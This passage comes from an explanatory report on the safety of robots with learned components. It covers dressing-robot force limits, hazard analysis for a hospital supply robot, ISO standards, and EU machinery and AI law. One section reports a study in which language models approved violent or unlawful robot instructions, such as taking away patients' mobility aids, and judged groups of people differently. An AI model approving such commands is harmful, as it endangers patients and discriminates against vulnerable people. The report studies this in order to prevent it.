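and require Ω to stay below a chosen limit. Here v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot's hand and the person's hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and e describes how much they bounce apart, from 0 for no rebound to 1 for a perfect one. If the robot's moving mass is 4 kilograms, the person's is 2 and there is no rebound, a limit of 1 allows the two to meet at up to 0.75 metres per second. What counts is their relative speed, so the robot may move faster alongside an arm that is moving the same way.

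Li's team calls Ω the maximum impact force, but the formula gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. An impulse of 1 newton-second means an average force of 10 newtons if the contact lasts a tenth of a second, and 1,000 newtons if it lasts a thousandth. The limit therefore protects people only if someone has also checked how soft the robot's hand is and which part of the body it might hit.

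The planner predicts the person's movements with a learned statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. For each future moment, it calculates a region that should contain the person's hand and another that should contain the hand's velocity. The robot's planned movement must be safe for every position and velocity in those regions, and must end with the robot at rest. If the planner can't find a new plan, the robot finishes the last safe one and stops. In theory, this keeps the person safe with a chosen probability over the whole session, which is a stronger guarantee than the same probability at each step. If a robot had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe at each step, and the steps were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

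The team compared this planner with one that only avoided collisions. The same woman wore the jacket in every trial, and the team varied how far the robot's hand could be from her arm.

| Largest distance from the arm | Gentle impacts allowed | Collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 29.30 s | 223.52 s |
| 8.5 cm | 23.22 s | 87.02 s |
| 9 cm | 22.57 s | 25.78 s |

The robot could still complete the task while avoiding collisions, but with the tightest armhole it took nearly eight times as long as when contact was permitted, because it had to collect more data about her movements before it could find a path. One extra centimetre removed most of the difference, so the benefit of permitting contact depends heavily on how tight the clothing is.

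A trial with one person shows that the method can work but doesn't show how often it would hurt someone. The proof also relies on the simplifying assumptions that the robot's hand and the person's hand are points and that she always reacts the same way to the same situation. For the dressing trial, the team also assumed that her elbow never bends. They set the width of the prediction regions manually because the theoretical value was too cautious for the robot to finish, so the proven probability does not strictly apply to the trial.

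The rule also doesn't cover the jacket. A sleeve can twist a stiff shoulder even when the robot's hand stays well clear of it. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) addresses this danger more directly by limiting the force measured at the robot's wrist to 5.4 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. The researchers based the limit on the forces in successful, safe trials and expected it to be comfortable. They trained a model of the forces on 264 dressing trials with 11 people and tested the system on 10 others. But a wrist sensor measures only the total pull and can't detect where the cloth presses, and a patient with an injured shoulder may need a much lower limit.

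Learning is useful for robots that dress people because people don't keep their arms still. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) tested a learned system on people who moved freely or followed set patterns, including using a phone. The robot responded to their movements, for example by tilting its gripper backwards when someone raised a shoulder. The system got the garment further onto the arm than every other method tested, and participants found it more comfortable. A designer could let such a system choose the movement and use a separate force sensor to stop the robot when the pull gets too strong.

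Stopping the robot is not always enough, although Li and colleagues assume that a person can't injure herself once it is standing still. A patient who loses her balance with one arm in a sleeve is still attached to the robot, so the safe state may have to include releasing the garment. She also needs a way to trigger the release herself. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, combine a safety controller with a chatbot. In any such design, a person in pain should be able to trigger the release without having to make the chatbot understand her.

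### Language models that accept harmful instructions

Interaction components can also cause harm when they interpret a sentence correctly. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several highly rated language models on decisions that a robot might use them to make. In part of the study, they examined whether a model treated people differently because of their race, gender, disability, nationality or religion. The tasks included choosing how close to approach someone, which facial expression to show, and how to behave in a rescue or when helping at home. The researchers used established methods for connecting language models to robots, such as SayCan, in which the model estimates how likely each action on a fixed list is to help with the task.

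In the other part of the study, the researchers tested whether the models would approve dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions when users could phrase them freely. All the models failed. They accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids, to make false statements that could cause accidents, and to commit sexual predation. They also labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

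Such answers could lead to injuries that no distance sensor would prevent. If a robot takes away a patient's walking frame, she may fall long after the robot has left. If it stays farther from disabled patients than from others, it may be too far away to notice when one needs help. A fixed list of actions reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the robot can still combine reasonable actions, such as "pick up the walking frame" and "go to the storeroom", into a harmful sequence.

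The study tested what the models would approve, so it does not show how often a working robot would carry out such an instruction. Many robots have no arm that could lift a walking frame. The models date from June 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Later tests such as ASIMOV-2.0 used newer models but concentrated on injuries and physical limits, so they don't show whether newer models still treat groups of people differently.

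Azeem and colleagues recommend that a robot that fails a safety test stay out of service until its developers find and correct the cause. If nobody can show that a model is safe for every request, they suggest that developers might instead validate the robot for particular operating conditions. This suits the supply robot, which needs to handle requests about deliveries and directions but does not need to accept an order to remove somebody's belongings.

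### Tracing a spoken request to its consequences

Engineers need to check more than whether the software understood the words to find such hazards. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* asks developers to identify how interactions between people and the robot could create hazards, and what training people need. It emphasizes the handover of control between the robot and a person, who has to know what is going on to take over safely.

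Suppose the patient recovering from a hip operation takes hold of the robot's rail and says, "Can you take me to X-ray?" The designer can list every output the interaction component might produce, assume each one is wrong, and work out what would happen to the patient. The values here are invented.

| Output | Possible error | What could happen to her | Control outside the learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
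| Start moving | Sets off before she is ready | The rail pulls her off balance | The robot moves only while both her hands press sensors in the rail |
| Walking pace | Chooses 0.9 m/s instead of 0.4 | She stumbles | Speed limit of 0.4 m/s whenever someone is using the rail |
| Destination | Takes "X-ray" for "exit" | She walks too far or ends up outside in the cold | Short list of permitted destinations, and she confirms the choice with a button |
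| Response to "stop" | Fails to recognise the word | The robot keeps pulling her | Stop button on the rail, and the robot stops if she lets go |
| Answer to "Can I manage without my frame?" | Says yes | She falls after the robot has left | Fixed reply that refers her to a nurse |

The interaction component must not be able to exceed the robot's speed limit. It may slow the robot if the patient sounds tired, because a learned output that can only make the robot more cautious leaves the basic protection in place. A physiotherapist could set the limit for each patient, and the robot would otherwise default to the lowest setting.

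The stop button should connect directly to the safety controller, so that it still works if the speech computer crashes. Letting go of the rail is an even better stop signal, because a patient who is falling may not be able to find a button or speak. But the robot should not stop abruptly, because the patient might still be leaning on it. If it slows from 0.4 metres per second at 0.5 metres per second squared, it stops after 0.8 seconds and 16 centimetres. The robot should also obey a spoken "stop" whenever it recognises one, and should stop if it is unsure, but the assurance case should not rely on speech recognition.

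The risk in the last row of the table is the hardest to control. A fixed reply works only if the software recognises that the patient has asked for medical advice, and she could ask in many ways. The designer could restrict the robot to a few dozen approved sentences, which would prevent it from inventing advice, but it could still choose the wrong sentence. If she asks whether she can manage without her walking frame and the robot says "Yes, we have arrived," she may take the "Yes" as her answer. Someone therefore has to check whether each approved sentence could mislead a patient who has asked a different question from the one it was written to answer.

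Staff also need training. A nurse who takes over with a remote control must know when a patient is holding the rail, which she may not be able to see from the front. A warning light and a speed limit that still applies under manual control would protect the patient better than relying on the nurse's memory.

Tests with the intended users can reveal hazards that the designers missed. Healthy engineers may grip the rail firmly with both hands, but a stroke patient may be able to use only one, so the robot would never start for her. A relative might then hold down the other sensor, defeating the protection. But such tests can easily miss rare failures. If five patients with slurred speech all stop the robot by voice, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This is another reason to have a physical stop.

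### No agreed correct response

Engineers can measure whether a robot stopped in time, but people often disagree about what it should have done. Menon and Holthaus give the example of a robot that may follow a child into a bedroom but should not follow an adult. At some point as the child grows up, the right behaviour changes. A patient at high risk of falling may want the robot to leave her alone in the bathroom, while her daughter wants it to stay. More training data can show how many people take each side, but not who should decide.

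The same instruction can also be right or wrong depending on who gives it and why. A nurse may ask the robot to move a patient's walking frame so that she can get a bed through. An abusive relative may ask for the same thing to keep the patient from leaving her room. If the robot refused all such requests, the nurse could not get the bed through, but if it obeyed them all, it would help the relative confine the patient. A rule that keeps the frame within its owner's reach might satisfy both the nurse and the patient, but the robot would have to know who owns the frame and how far that person can reach. It would probably need learned perception for this, and an error could leave the patient unable to reach her frame.

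People also change their behaviour once they are used to a robot. A patient who has reached X-ray safely ten times may stop watching the floor. Visitors who learn that the robot always stops may step in front of it more often, and staff who have heard too many routine announcements may no longer notice an urgent one. With each change, the robot operates in conditions that differ from those in which the hospital tested it, even if the software stays the same. The hospital can track some of this by recording how often and how quickly people respond to warnings, and how often they press the stop button. A falling response rate may mean that people have lost confidence in the robot or that it has started to warn them about things that don't matter, so someone has to go to the ward and ask.

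## What standards and law require of learned components

A manufacturer could sell a supply robot without doing most of the tests described so far, unless a law, a standard or a cautious hospital required them. Current rules mostly specify what a safety function must achieve and who has to check it, and they rarely mention machine learning. In practice, a robot is therefore much easier to bring to market if its learned components stay outside the safety function.

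Standards are voluntary, but companies often have little choice about following them. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported a talk by Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at A3, the American automation industry's trade association. She said that a company has to comply with a standard once its customers or regulators demand certification. In the European Union, some standards also have legal effect. If the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another solution but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

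### Robot standards and the detection of people

The applicable ISO standard depends on the kind of robot.

| Standard | Robots covered | Detection of people | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Fences, light curtains or a monitored separation distance, depending on the risk | No specific requirements |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Sensing and stopping, with a performance level based on the risk | A general rule on wrong autonomous decisions |
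| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | Detection of two test cylinders in the truck's path, at PL d | No specific requirements |
| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance | Not yet published | Not yet published |

None of these standards fully covers the supply robot. ISO 10218 excludes robots that serve the public. ISO 3691-4 suits a robot that tows linen through a basement, but it refers designers of trucks for public areas to ISO 13482. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO has been preparing a revision that extends it to service robots in general. A robot that works in the basement at night and on the wards by day may therefore have to meet parts of two standards.

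The existing tests suit distance sensors better than neural networks. ISO 3691-4 uses two test cylinders. One stands upright and is 7 centimetres wide, like a leg. The other lies across the path and is 20 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres long, like a person on the floor. A laser scanner that detects a cylinder will usually detect a leg of the same size at the same height. A network trained to recognise people might ignore a plain cylinder and still find every patient. Its developer could also train it on cylinders until it passed, but it might then miss a patient under a blanket. An assessor could not judge from the test in either case how well the network detects people.

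ISO 13482 comes closest to addressing learned software. It requires designers to prevent a robot's wrong decisions from causing an unacceptable risk, for instance by making its sensing more reliable or restricting what it may do. The rule applies to both hand-written and trained programs, and it covers collisions as well as other mistakes, such as handing a child a hot drink. But it doesn't set a maximum error rate for trained detectors or specify a test for measuring one.

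The gap is wider for robots that fall over when they lose power. ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1 in May 2025, and Franklin expected publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They could not agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so the standard will cover robots that need to balance, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO has also set up a separate group on data sets for humanoids, which is to discuss the quality of training data.

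Researchers have been slow to use even the existing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards. A manufacturer who wants to certify a method from this literature may therefore find that nobody has tested it against the relevant requirements.

### Grading a learned component by its role

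ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, deals with learning more directly. It grades a learned component by its role in the machine and by how well engineers can assure its safety with known methods. The table gives examples of the role grades for the supply robot.

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example on the supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what the safety function does | A network decides whether the robot must stop for something under a trolley |
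| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make that decision | A network warns that the scanner's window is getting dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A program proposes protective zones, which engineers check and fix |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner avoids crowds, so the scanner has to stop the robot less often |
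| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Speech software on a separate computer with no access to the drive |

The other grade has three classes. Engineers can assure a Class I component with existing functional safety standards. A short formula whose numbers came from training might qualify, because an assessor can read and check it. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can supplement them with known methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

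A large network that detects people is not in Class I, but whether it belongs in Class II or Class III is disputed. Supporters of learned safety functions can argue for Class II because methods such as York's AMLAS specify what evidence to collect. Sceptics can reply that a method is sufficient only if it can show that the miss rate is low enough. The sceptics have the better case when a detector is allowed to miss only one person in 2 million, but Class II is more plausible for a slow robot with a soft bumper.

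TR 5469 is a technical report that only gives guidance, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it as it would with a standard. The TS 22440 series is to add requirements. Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at Nvidia, which is helping to develop standards in this field, told a conference in early 2026 that he expected the series to become central, ZDNet Korea reported. He said it covers risk analysis, failure analysis, verification and monitoring, and that its requirements get stricter as the model becomes more complex and its role more important. Until a finished text is available, a manufacturer can use the drafts to organise its evidence but can't rely on an assessor accepting the result.

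Mariani recommends combining redundant and diverse components with a safety monitor. The monitor would detect when the robot had left its operating conditions, restrict the robot's behaviour when the model was uncertain, and switch to another system if necessary. Mariani expects learned models to control robots but still wants a separate check on them, similar to the verified safety layer described earlier.

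### What European law requires of every safety function

The main law for the supply robot is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its definition of a safety component includes software if the manufacturer sells it separately.

An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices intended to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" that could create a risk. A scanner that stops the robot for anything it detects suits this requirement well, because the robot doesn't need to distinguish a child from a trolley. The wording doesn't exclude a learned detector, but the manufacturer would have to show that it also detects obstacles it was not trained to recognise.

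Several other requirements limit what learning may do, wherever it sits in the robot:

- Once something has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A learned component therefore can't cancel a stop that the scanner has ordered. It could still classify the object before the safety system decides whether to order one.
- The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A robot that shortened its protective zone after a month without incidents would break this rule.
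- A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Someone must also be able to correct the machine at any time.
- Manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, they must also enable recording of the data behind safety decisions and keep it for one year.

The regulation sets no permitted miss rate. It requires that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this is a guarantee no neural network could give. Another clause makes the requirement workable. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. An assessor therefore has to judge what "as close as possible" means for a person detector, with no numerical limit or harmonised standard to refer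 to.

The law also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, including through words and gestures, and to tell operators what it is going to do and why. Learned components are useful for these tasks. This requirement concerns communication, and meeting it does not satisfy any of the requirements for stopping.

### When an outside body must assess the product

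For most machines, the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity is enough. For the exceptions listed in the regulation, the manufacturer may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety component sold separately, or system built into a machine, that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Always a notified body |
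| Device for detecting people, or logic unit for safety functions, sold separately | The manufacturer alone if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Machine on neither list, such as a supply robot that uses a certified scanner to stop | The manufacturer alone |

When a learned system is built into a robot, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the whole robot. If the robot's maker buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, installing it doesn't by itself require a second assessment.

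A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose among three procedures. The body can examine one type of product, which the manufacturer then reproduces. It can approve and monitor the company's quality system for design and production. Or it can examine each machine, which makes little sense for a fleet. The quality-system procedure probably best suits a company that retrains its detector often, but the result then depends heavily on how well the company tests each version.

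The EU deliberately singled out learned safety functions for outside checks. In May 2022, a European Parliament committee voted for stricter outside checks on risky products, including machines with AI, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines*. The final law makes such checks compulsory for only six categories of product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists learned safety components among them, along with vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

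### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most person detectors don't learn after delivery. The developer trains the network, fixes its weights and installs the same copy on every robot. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess such a network only if it has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define.

On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can change after the sale. This is the ordinary meaning of the words, and parts of the text support it. The general principles on risk assessment refer to hazards that might arise during the machine's life as "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, and the control requirements mention a learning phase. A frozen network does not evolve in this sense, because it will always produce the same answer for the same image.

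The broad reading relies on the purpose of the rule. The European Union explains in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, that it requires outside assessment because these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. If those features are the reason for the rule, freezing the network removes little of the danger.

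One recital excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but it doesn't settle whether a frozen network is excluded. A frozen network can no longer learn, so it meets the first condition. It is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed its rules for recognising a person. If the exclusion requires both, it probably doesn't cover a frozen network.

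The testing company Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading. It argues that safety systems with static, pre-trained models would generally count as self-evolving because they respond to new patterns. It concludes that most learned components in machinery will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this interpretation. Its argument would also apply to a simple formula, which can produce a result from a new measurement without evolving.

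The guide to the regulation that the European Commission is writing could clarify the term, but the consultancy IBF Solutions describes the chapters released so far as drafts that may still change. The guide would influence assessors, though only a court can give a binding interpretation. Since the regulation's wording better supports the narrow reading but the reasons behind it support the broad one, a manufacturer planning a learned safety function would be wise to budget for an outside assessment.

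The choice of reading matters less for a detector sold on its own. A camera sensor for detecting people is on the list of protective devices even if its frozen network is not self-evolving. Its manufacturer could avoid outside assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard for AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation. The reading matters much more when the robot's maker develops the detector and builds it in. On the narrow reading, that detector would be on neither list, so the robot's maker could assess it without an outside body, even though the same network could need outside assessment if another company sold it as a sensor.

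### The AI Act after the amendments of July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as managing the quality of training data, testing accuracy and maintaining human oversight. As adopted, it classified AI in a product as high-risk if the AI was a safety component or the product itself, and the product needed outside assessment under laws such as the Machinery Regulation. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects how both laws apply. If a frozen, built-in detector doesn't need outside assessment, the high-risk duties may not apply to it either.

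In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
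| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recognising emotions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in other listed products; the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation must apply by this date |

For about 18 months, between January 2027 and August 2028, a learned safety function may have to meet only the general machinery requirements, with no detailed ones for AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, manufacturers may also use them to show that a high-risk system meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

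EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the change aims to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them. Manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI and the machine, but EUROGIP says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, because workers may be killed or seriously injured if a protective AI system fails. The law requires a consistent level of protection, but no one can judge whether machinery keeps it until the new requirements exist.

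The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or efficiency, and this exclusion would cover most interaction software. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. The software that sets the walking pace for a patient holding the robot's rail could qualify, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. A separate speed limit outside the learned software would make it harder to argue that the software is a safety component.

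### Rules outside the European Union

The United Kingdom has two sets of rules. Great Britain's machinery regulations of 2008 follow the old EU directive and have no category for learned safety functions. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, and the Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the part of the Omnibus amending it does too. A robot with a built-in learned detector might therefore need an outside assessment for a hospital in Belfast but not for one in Liverpool.

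No general federal law in the United States requires official approval of a service robot before sale. Employers must by law protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but the federal workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots. Most of the pressure to make robots safe comes from voluntary standards, customers, insurers and the threat of lawsuits. A hospital can demand an independent assessment in its contract, but it does not have to. The lack of required approval makes it easier to introduce learned detectors, both useful and poor.

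China has started from the technology instead of the safety function. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry presented the country's first national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, more than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users developed the system. Its six parts include one on safety and ethics and one on computing, which covers data and the training and deployment of models. China thus plans to standardise how developers train a robot's model, which ISO's robot standards barely cover. But the system is a plan for a family of standards, and a manufacturer would need the individual standards to find out how often a detector may miss a person.

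### Two versions of the hospital robot

Two versions of the supply robot with the same camera and frozen network illustrate the effect of these rules. In the first, a certified scanner triggers every stop, and the network can only lower the speed limit. In the second, the scanner's zone shrinks so that the robot can drive under a linen trolley, and the network has to stop the robot if a child is under the trolley.

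| Question | Network outside the safety function | Network inside the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| What if it misses a child? | The scanner still stops the robot | The robot may drive into the child |
| Usage level in TR 5469 | C | A1 |
| Is there a harmonised standard for its task? | It doesn't need one for a safety function | No |
| Who assesses it in the EU from January 2027? | The manufacturer, with the rest of the robot | A notified body on the broad reading of "self-evolving"; the manufacturer on the narrow one |
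| Will it have to meet the new AI requirements by August 2028? | Probably not | Yes, if it needs outside assessment |
| What happens after retraining? | The manufacturer repeats its own checks | A notified body may also have to approve the change |

The regulation defines a safety function by its role in reducing a risk and by what happens when it fails, whatever the manufacturer calls the network. A practical test is to repeat the risk assessment with the network switched off. If the robot is still safe enough, the network falls outside the definition. A network that the manufacturer relies on to protect running children would fall within it, because the robot would not be safe enough without the network.

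The hospital can also trigger a new conformity assessment by modifying the robot. Suppose its engineers retrain the network on pictures from their own wards, which the manufacturer had not planned for. This is a substantial modification under the law if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the robot then needs additional protective devices that affect its safety controls. The hospital would then have to carry out the assessment, as a manufacturer would. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) singles out this duty on people who modify machinery as one of the regulation's significant effects.

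Neither version would be easy to certify if the robot were a humanoid. The regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and a loss of power must not create a hazard. The Siemens team could not certify its humanoid's stop because of the balance software, and moving the person detector outside the safety function would not solve that problem.

### Whether the incentive is a good one

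A company that can choose between these two versions has strong reasons to keep the network outside. It avoids the notified body's fees and the wait for an appointment, and it can correct the network whenever it likes. The law does not forbid the other version, but the company would have to pay for an assessment without knowing what evidence the assessor will accept.

Defenders of this arrangement can point to the law's criteria. The EU puts a category of product on the strict list if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Learned person detection meets both. It would be odd to let a company approve its own detector when experts have not agreed on how to test one. The rule also rightly directs scrutiny to the networks that a child's safety depends on.

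Critics can answer that the easiest way to comply may leave people less safe. A company might leave out the detector and let the robot drive under the trolley with only a bumper for protection, although an imperfect detector would have prevented some collisions with children. Or it might install the detector but claim no safety benefit for it, so that nobody outside the company measures how often it misses someone. Nurses who had repeatedly seen the robot slow down for children would still come to rely on it to do so. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to consider misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, but it doesn't require them to publish a miss rate.

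Slow review can also do harm. If a notified body took two months to review each new version, robots with a known weakness in detecting children would keep running the old version during that time, unless the hospital slowed them down or took them out of service. A company that assesses its own network could install the correction within days, but it could introduce a new fault just as quickly. It is therefore probably better for the company and the notified body to agree in advance which changes need a full review and which tests every version must pass.

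On balance, the incentive is prudent wherever a distance sensor is enough, as in most corridor driving, because the hospital loses little protection there by keeping the network out of the stopping decision. The critics are more convincing about tasks such as driving under a trolley, where a scanner can't protect the child. Even there, the main obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure the detector's performance, and abolishing the outside assessment would not provide one.

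The Commission can move learned safety components to the less strict list as methods improve. Manufacturers can assess their own products on that list if they follow harmonised standards. Member states had to supply accident data by July 2025 and must do so every five years. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose amendments (Machinery Expert Group, *MEG meeting minutes*, 2025). Accident data will be of limited help in judging learned safety functions while so few are in use, because a low number of injuries could mean either that the detectors work well or that hardly any robots depend on them.
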